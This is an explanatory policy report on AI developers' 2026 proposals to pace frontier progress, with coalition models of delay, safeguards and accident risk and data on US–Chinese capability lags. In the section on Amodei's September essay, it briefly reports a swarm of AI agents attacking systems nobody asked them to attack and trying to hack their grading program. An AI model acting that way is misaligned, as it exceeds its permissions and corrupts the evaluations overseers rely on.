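# Which AI developers must join for collective restraint to bind

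## The developers and the 2026 proposals to slow down

Collective restraint among AI developers is an agreement to advance the capabilities of their models more slowly, or to apply safeguards that would put a developer at a disadvantage if it applied them alone. Between July and November 2026, employees and heads of the leading AI companies published four proposals that point toward such an agreement. All four raise concerns about competition. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to companies that do not, and a rival's model may then create the danger the company hoped to avoid. The effect of an agreement therefore depends heavily on which developers join.

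### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company whose best model matches the most capable AI models or trails them by no more than about a year. Building such a model takes computing power (compute) from very large numbers of specialised chips, a huge stock of text and other data, and research staff who know how to use them. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Later phases reward the model for completing tasks, such as repairing software, and teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

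AI models have improved fairly regularly with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) counts more than a decade of evidence for it. Few companies can pay for the compute needed at the frontier, but others have two much cheaper ways to narrow the gap. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability, or they can start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it.

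AI systems took on more of the work of AI development in 2026. Models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei. The final stage of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train and test their own successors with no human involved. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, places the industry one stage before that, with AI doing most of the work while people supervise.

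This leaves less time for safety work. Suppose evaluators need three months to test a model and a safety team needs another six to fix the faults they find. If a new generation takes twelve months to build, the fixes are ready before the successor appears. If it takes four months, two successors appear before the fixes are ready, and each may have new faults. AI can speed up testing and fixing too, so safety work need not fall that far behind, but nothing guarantees that it will speed up as much as development does. Pacing is meant to address this problem by slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

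### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading AI developers. The others trail by varying amounts, though some have the money and chips to narrow the gap.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive.
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, including the GPT-6 Astra line. Sam Altman is chief executive and Jakub Pachocki chief scientist.
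- Google builds the Gemini models at its laboratory Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models.
- xAI, founded by Elon Musk in 2023 and the maker of Grok, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI.
- Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and also has a "superintelligence" team of its own under Mustafa Suleyman, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. The word means AI well beyond human ability.
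- Amazon rents out computing power, holds a stake in Anthropic and trains its own models.
- Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and publishes the weights of many of its models.
- The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu and ByteDance. Several of them release strong open-weight models.
- Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are young laboratories with founders from OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is chief scientist of the first, and Ilya Sutskever, once OpenAI's chief scientist, runs the second.

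Anthropic began the same way as the last two and became a leading developer within about five years, so a count of today's leaders may soon be out of date.

### July: employees ask for the tools

The earliest of the four proposals, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from 1,171 employees of frontier companies. They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the means to slow down deliberately and together. They made one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing.

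The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as did Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. A later copy has 1,386 signatories, including Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The first twenty people listed all work for OpenAI or its foundation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence.

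None of this committed the signatories' employers to anything. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but they left open who would have to slow, by how much, and what would happen to a company or country that refused. Some of them held views that implied very different sets of participants. Schulman hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, whereas Sutskever thought the idea "works only if it is done internationally".

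### September: Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of a leading company, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI's role in building AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

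Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Present models do misbehave in instructive ways, so an extra year or two would now be time that safety researchers could use. The plan for gaining it has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
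2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this, Amodei noted, is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step could take several forms. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most feasible was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

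The plan thus covers every frontier developer, but the consequences of staying out differ. Amodei would have governments compel American or European companies that decline to join. He has no such remedy for China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he acknowledges that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

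Berkowitz's timings, in US Eastern time, put the publication of Amodei's essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had stayed away from earlier joint calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., calling the direction correct and adding that "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also came out in favour, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented two days before (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*).

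The commitments made that day were limited. Altman made a definite promise that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators, and said it did not need to wait for a statute or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction but gave no date or amount. Berkowitz's chronology includes no head of Meta, Amazon or Mistral, and Berkowitz saw nothing comparable happening in China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the whole effort was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

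Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, incident reporting and compatible national and international standards. But the company also put building an automated AI researcher first among its goals. It planned to work with this system on alignment and keep people in the loop. According to Outlook Business, Pachocki had already argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone.

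### November: a law for everyone near the frontier

By the end of November, Amodei no longer wanted to rely on agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a US law with five principles. Amodei's reason for a law was that even if most frontier companies behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

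Under the first principle, companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. Its main instrument is a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days and letting an agency lengthen the period. The fifth would moderate the pace of the whole industry. In Parekh's account, it would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

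Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the waiting period using a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the waiting period started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Lifland considers a generous assumption, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule binding every American company would cause a delay of months, while Lifland thinks many years are needed. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that China has to be part of the agreement.

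Amodei would pair domestic rules with measures to hold China back from outside: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on remote use of data centres, tighter security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. The domestic rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes. A new American laboratory would be exempt while it was small and covered as it caught up, so the rules deal with domestic latecomers reasonably well. They would not cover a foreign developer, even if it obtained enough chips, or trained on enough of a stronger model's outputs, to catch up.

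Until a law exists, Amodei is counting on other developers to follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and put off training its next model. By then, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended embedded evaluators and similar steps to the industry. Amodei calls the way such practices spread a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so draws its rivals into both races, when it could set an example from second place too. Setting an example is also a weak way to get rivals to slow down, because a developer that slows down gives them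 a chance to get ahead, whereas a safety practice that attracts recruits can spread by imitation.

### November: OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI took a different line, with a limit on how capable AI may become in place of a limit on speed. Pachocki had prepared the ground a week earlier. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki asked rival laboratories to promise not to cross common limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens its logarithm is

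log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means a lower score. OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

A common limit needs a common scale, but a per-token score would not treat all developers' models equally. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so a per-token score would place an Anthropic model nearer to any fixed limit than an equally able OpenAI model. Scoring per character would remove that particular distortion. Until developers settle such details, each has reason to favour the measure that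 places its own models further from the limit.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the idea company policy. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that "every frontier lab should be willing" to commit to the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not specify where the first limit lies, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

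The proposals also do not address what happens if a laboratory never accepts their limits. A limit of this kind stops the leader first and does not restrict a follower until the follower reaches the same point, so followers should have little to lose by signing early. But a follower that has not signed can catch up while the leaders wait, and then overtake them.

All four proposals aim to cover every frontier developer, and Amodei's and the employees' extend beyond the United States. Getting every developer to agree will be hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which describes Altman taking staff through three pacing proposals, predicts that OpenAI will face a "reality check" on this. Some developers will probably stay outside, either because they decline to join or because they do not exist yet. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are usually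 within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. Restraint may have to begin with only some developers, which raises the question of how few are enough.

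## What it means for restraint to bind

The minimum number of developers that must join depends on what they are trying to achieve, and the 2026 proposals mix three aims. The first is to delay a given capability, so that no developer anywhere reaches it before a certain date. The second is to ensure that nobody can use a dangerous capability, if it exists, without safeguards such as refusals and monitoring. The third is to lower the total risk of accidents across all developers that might cause one.

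The developers that accept a restraint form a coalition, and every other developer is an outsider. A coalition is sufficient if its members together achieve the stated aim whatever outsiders do. A member is pivotal if the coalition would no longer be sufficient without it. Restraint binds when the coalition is sufficient, which depends on the aim and the target. Five companies might be sufficient for a six-month delay but far too few for a two-year one.

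Writers on pacing differ in their aims. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing solely as delay, meaning intervention to postpone when developers build AIs of a given capability. Amodei, in the second of the two essays, starts from the other two aims. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its own developer chose and tested, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully that developer trained it.

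An agreement can reduce the risk of an accident and still bring advanced AI sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. The numbers are illustrative. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule makes every laboratory raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance falls to 54 percent. But the laboratories respond to the lower danger by moving more compute into capability research, which shortens the period to about 16 months by the model's arrival formula.

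### How contributions combine

In economics, a public good is something everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety, which companies may undersupply because each pays for its own precautions while everyone benefits. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, adds that much depends on whether the outcome is determined by one actor's effort or by the efforts of many.

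The economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods along these lines in 1983, by how individual efforts combine into the total. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the three patterns with a city's defences:

- Summed: the builders all work on one wall, and its strength depends on their total effort.
- Weakest-link: the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
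- Best-shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Capability follows the best-shot pattern, since the world's most capable model is the best developer's, however little the others have done. Delay, by contrast, is a weakest-link good, because a capability arrives as soon as the first developer reaches it. Safeguards are also a weakest-link good, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the least protected one. Accident risk is the sum of the risks from each developer.

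Safety research is often a best-shot good, though none of the three aims is. If one developer finds a reliable way to align models and publishes it, everyone can use it. A rich developer or country might pay for such work whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call such an actor a "privileged group". This is a stronger condition than sufficiency because it requires willingness as well as ability. For example, five companies may be able to delay a capability by six months but not want to.

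Theory predicts the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong experimental support for this. The prediction does not carry over well to delay and safeguards. Varian's model assumes that a participant that does less than the others gains only the effort it saves, but a developer that abandons restraint may also gain customers and the lead.

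Varian's results on group size apply only partly to AI developers. If participants differ in how burdensome they find the effort, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the outcome depends on whoever finds it most burdensome. This result applies to safeguards. In Varian's model, adding participants also makes a summed system more reliable, because each might contribute effort, but another AI developer mainly adds another source of accidents.

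### Delay

Let t_i be the date at which developer i would reach capability level L. Without restraint, L arrives at the smallest t_i of all. If the members of a coalition S hold back for as long as necessary, L arrives when the first outsider gets there. The coalition therefore gains

delay(S) = (smallest t_i among outsiders) − (smallest t_i among all developers).

A developer's lag is how long after the first developer it reaches L. The delay a coalition achieves therefore equals the shortest lag among developers outside it. To delay L by D months, a coalition must include every developer whose lag is shorter than D months.

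Take seven invented developers, A to G, with lags of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 months.

| Coalition | Nearest outsider | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 2 months |
| A to C | D | 4 months |
| A to D | E | 5 months |
| A to E | F | 8 months |
| A to F | G | 9 months |
| B to G, without the leader | A | none |

A three-month delay needs three members, who could extend it to four months. A six-month delay needs five. If all seven laboratories join, only the agreement limits the delay, unless someone founds another laboratory.

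In the five-member coalition with a six-month target, every member is pivotal. If B leaves, the delay drops to one month, and recruiting F and G does not restore it. F would not be pivotal if it joined, since the other five can achieve the six-month delay without it. A short delay therefore requires the developers near the front, who have no substitutes, but not those at the back.

Delay also differs here from a textbook weakest-link good, in which everyone has to contribute. F and G contribute eight and nine months simply by being slow, so a few leaders can achieve a short delay by themselves. This advantage disappears as the target delay grows. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years of slowdown, the coalition must include every developer that could reach L within those years, even ones that do not exist yet. The number of such developers will probably rise over time. According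 to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), better algorithms will shrink the chip cluster that inspectors would have to watch by a factor of three each year if current trends continue. After three years, inspectors would have to watch clusters one twenty-seventh the original size.

Anthropic's postponement of its next model is a small real example. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. By the formula, the postponement delays the frontier by six weeks only if Anthropic would have been first and the runner-up is at least six weeks behind. Otherwise it delays the frontier by less, or not at all. But Amodei's main reasons were better alignment and better security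 for the model's weights, and Anthropic gets those benefits whatever its rivals do.

In the formula, each outsider's t_i has to be the date it would reach L while the coalition holds back, which may differ from its date in an open race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes a follower's calendar lag from its catch-up time, the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because most of its progress had come from ideas spreading from the leader. Outsiders might also speed up, so a coalition that wants to be sufficient whatever they do should use the earliest date each could reach L.

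The calculation also depends on whose dates it includes. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing within a given jurisdiction, which may be one country or the world. If F and G are foreign, a national law that binds A to E can delay L at home for as long as the government likes, but it delays L worldwide by only eight months. Lifland and colleagues expect a domestic slowdown to hold back Chinese developers somewhat too, since they would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

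A developer can sign an agreement without having to slow down. Lifland calls pacing conditional when it applies only in certain cases, such as after a bad risk assessment, so one company may have to slow down in a week when another does not. If all seven developers accept such a rule and A passes its assessment, A reaches L on its original date, so the delay is zero. The rule may still have lowered the risk of an accident.

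### Safeguards

Now suppose that the members do not slow down but put strong safeguards on L, while outsiders release it with none. L is available from month 0, and the first version without safeguards appears when the nearest outsider reaches L. The months in the table stay the same, but they now measure how long L exists only behind safeguards. If the members are A, B and C, that period is four months.

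Members can use that time to prepare. If L is the ability to find serious flaws in software, they can find and repair many of them before D releases a model that will help anyone exploit them. One developer can do much of this work for everybody, which adds a best-shot element to what is otherwise a weakest-link problem. The danger also depends on how many people can use the model with the weakest safeguards. A careless outsider with a few hundred customers is less dangerous than one with a hundred million, though a handful of determined users may be enough for a biological attack.

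Lasting protection requires all seven developers, but they do not all have to join on the first day. D becomes pivotal in month 4, E in month 5 and G in month 9. The leaders can therefore begin alone and add each developer as it approaches L, provided each one joins in time. If the goal is only delay, the four months gained still count even if D then refuses every further request.

An outsider that publishes its weights removes the chance to correct a failure. Suppose an eighth developer, Z, lags by six months and releases its weights openly. A to E are sufficient to keep L behind safeguards until month 6. After that, no coalition is sufficient, because Z cannot recall the copies even if it joins later. If Z had kept its model on its own servers, it could have added safeguards in month 7 and ended most of the exposure. Restraint therefore depends on reaching an agreement with Z before the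 release.

Z also shortens the delay that A to E can gain, from eight months against the original outsiders to six. F and G no longer have to develop L themselves, since they can start from Z's model in month 6 and reach the next level sooner. The members' safeguards remain useful only for abilities that Z's model lacks.

Gan describes one situation in which openness would help. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Z's release alone meets none of the model's conditions, and universal publication would defeat the aim of safeguards because everyone could then build L.

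### Accident risk

For accidents, give each developer a cumulative hazard h_i, the rate at which it might cause a catastrophe added up over the whole period. If the developers' accidents are independent, the hazards sum, and

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

If each of the seven developers has a hazard of 0.1 with no coalition, the total hazard is 0.7 and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. If joining a coalition cuts a developer's hazard to 0.02, the chance of catastrophe falls to 37 percent with three members, 26 percent with five and 13 percent with all seven.

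The leader has no special role in this calculation. B to G gained no delay without A, but they lower the chance to 20 percent, just as A to F do. If the target is 30 percent or less, any five of the seven are sufficient. Each of those five is pivotal until a sixth joins. The coalition can then survive a defection, which a coalition for delay often cannot.

In practice the hazards will not be equal. Developers with stronger models probably pose more of the danger, though a careless developer that is behind might pose more than a careful one that is ahead. If A accounted for half the original total hazard, the other six could lower the chance only to 34 percent.

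Because hazards add up and probabilities do not, the last members to join are more valuable when the overall danger is high. Gan's three laboratories would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent under a common rule on research. If one adopts the rule and the other two carry on as before, the hazard falls by a third of the full reduction, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 61 percent, a fifth of the possible improvement. A second laboratory brings it to about 40 percent, and the third accounts for almost half of the total gain. Gan's own figure for one restrained laboratory is slightly lower, at 57 percent, because in the model its rivals ease off a little.

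In another of Gan's models, by contrast, it hardly matters whether the trailing country joins a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a race between two countries, one six months ahead of the other, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers that chance to 29 percent, and a pause by both lowers it to 27 percent.

This assumes that the first country to finish its programme ends the danger from both, perhaps by some defensive intervention. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the assumption holds, and 79 percent if each country's programme stays dangerous until it is complete. So the size of the coalition needed to prevent accidents depends a great deal on whether a careful leader could protect the world from a careless follower, and nobody has shown that it could.

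Z again adds more hazard than an ordinary outsider would. If training its model contributes a hazard of 0.1 and the people who download, alter and run it contribute another 0.2, Z raises the chance of catastrophe from 13 to 36 percent, even with all seven original developers in the coalition. The coalition's precautions are still worth having, because without them the chance would be 63 percent.

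The sum is an approximation. Developers use similar methods and train their models on one another's outputs, so the same hidden fault may appear in several models. A fault shared by seven models may be less dangerous than seven unrelated faults, because discovering it once could allow all seven to be fixed. It may also be more dangerous, because all seven models could fail at the same time.

### A member that trains but does not release

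Suppose A trains a model to level L during the agreement and keeps it inside the company. If the agreement counts only public releases, A has complied. But A can use the model to help build its successor, which is the process that pacing is supposed to slow down. The date that matters for delay is therefore when a model with the capability first exists anywhere, and by that standard A has broken the agreement.

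The simplest option in Lifland and colleagues' plan is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which explicitly covers internal ones. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A could then have its model but would lose much of the advantage. This is hard to enforce because auditors would have to distinguish A's internal work from its work for customers, as Lifland points out, and check that A was not doing its research through its own public products or another company's.

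Safeguards can still achieve their aim as long as nobody steals the weights, but the risk of accidents remains even then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having a model in use, which grows with every month of use. A takes on all of the first danger and, through internal use, part of the second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore argues for stopping before dangerous models are trained. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm in use, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train other models.

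### An outsider that leads in one field

Suppose G, though nine months behind in general, specialises in biology and is three months ahead of A in designing dangerous pathogens. G then leads in that capability, and a coalition of the other six would not delay its arrival. A coalition may be sufficient for one dangerous capability and useless for another, so each capability needs its own list of lags.

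A general measure of ability would miss the problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest that governments track a unified metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's proposed limits rely on how well a model predicts text. A specialised biology model could score poorly on both and still be the most dangerous of its kind. A general capability limit would therefore let G continue until it was too late.

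The same fact makes a narrow agreement easier to design. The other developers need G to join from the first day, but only for biology. This fits Amodei's judgement that a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses is the most feasible kind of agreement with China.

### An agreement that expires

If the agreement has an end date, the delay lasts as long as the agreement or as long as the closest outside developer is behind, whichever is shorter. If A to E agree to wait three months, they gain three months, but A to C could have gained the same three months without D and E.

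The delay to later capabilities may be even shorter, because companies keep buying chips while they wait. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much compute. It can match its originally planned pace with one eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half. If it returns to using half, it moves faster than it would have a year earlier. Gan's equations then imply that a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff period delays the end of that period by only about five months.

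Research on algorithms can shrink the delay further. Lifland warns of a "software overhang" if an agreement restricts only training runs. Researchers keep finding better methods, and companies apply them all at once when training resumes. In the meantime, outsiders can learn or steal the unused methods.

A longer agreement avoids an early restart, but the lags its members based it on go out of date. Gan calculates how long a follower that secretly broke a joint pause would take to catch up with the halted leader. The time falls from 12 months on the first day of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because the follower's own chip supply grows while the leader's models stand still. The same growth helps outsiders, so the members would have to count them again at each renewal.

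A temporary pause can lower accident risk permanently, because what safety researchers learn during it also makes later models safer. In Gan's calibration, there is no reason to slow down without that learning, because developers would spend longer exposed to the models they already had and then face the same dangers in the next ones.

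## How far outsiders trail the leaders

The number of members a coalition needs depends on how closely developers follow one another. Evaluators can't observe these lags directly, so they give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into a score, and estimate how long ago the leading model had the score that a follower has now. Their estimates for the best Chinese models of 2026 range from less than two months to about nine months.

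### How a score becomes a lag

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by putting models and many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k. A computer program chooses the values that best fit all known results under the rule

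expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If a benchmark had a slope of 0.2, a model eight points above its difficulty should score 83 percent. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

One way to convert a gap in points into months is to find when the leading models had similar scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The best models scored about 150 from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5. That puts Kimi K2.6 between five and eight and a half months behind.

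The other way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the best model that was public just before its release, which is a little over five months of progress at that rate.

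The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. By Epoch's measure, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. But Epoch used a lenient rule, which counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the random resamplings used to measure uncertainty. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the average would be six months. Dividing the average score gap of eight points by progress of 14 points a year gives nearly seven months. A coalition that wants a five-month delay would need the best open-weight developers to join if the gap is four months, but not if it is six or seven.

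### Lags from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the leaders by seven months on average and never by less than four. The longest lag in its record was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was still ahead of every Chinese model that December. By Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

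The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models, partly on questions it keeps private. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the June model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to GPT-5.2, then six months old. Readers might suspect CAISI of favouring American models, because its remit includes assessing the AI of "adversaries", according to its parent agency, NIST. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

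In July 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models seemed almost to close. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch's index. The first index gave 58 percent of its weight to coding and agent tasks, where Kimi K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

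| Period or release | Models | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese | Epoch AI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight | Epoch AI | 3 on average |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight | Epoch AI | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2 |
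| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. Even a small percentage gap can represent a long lag. On Epoch's scale, the eight-point gap of early 2026 was only about 5 percent of the leader's score, but it corresponded to a lag of four to seven months.

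By December the gap had widened. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis ranking of 8 December, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the tenth model had 51. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, and on the new version the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The gap was only four points in January, but comparing that figure with December's is unfair because it comes from the old version. The new version gives 60 percent of its weight, up from 45, to tests whose questions or answers are private, and it gives more weight to long, complex tasks.

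Because three companies hold all of the top ten places, the tenth model is a poor guide to the tenth developer. The 14-point gap between first and tenth measures how far those companies' cheaper models trail their best ones.

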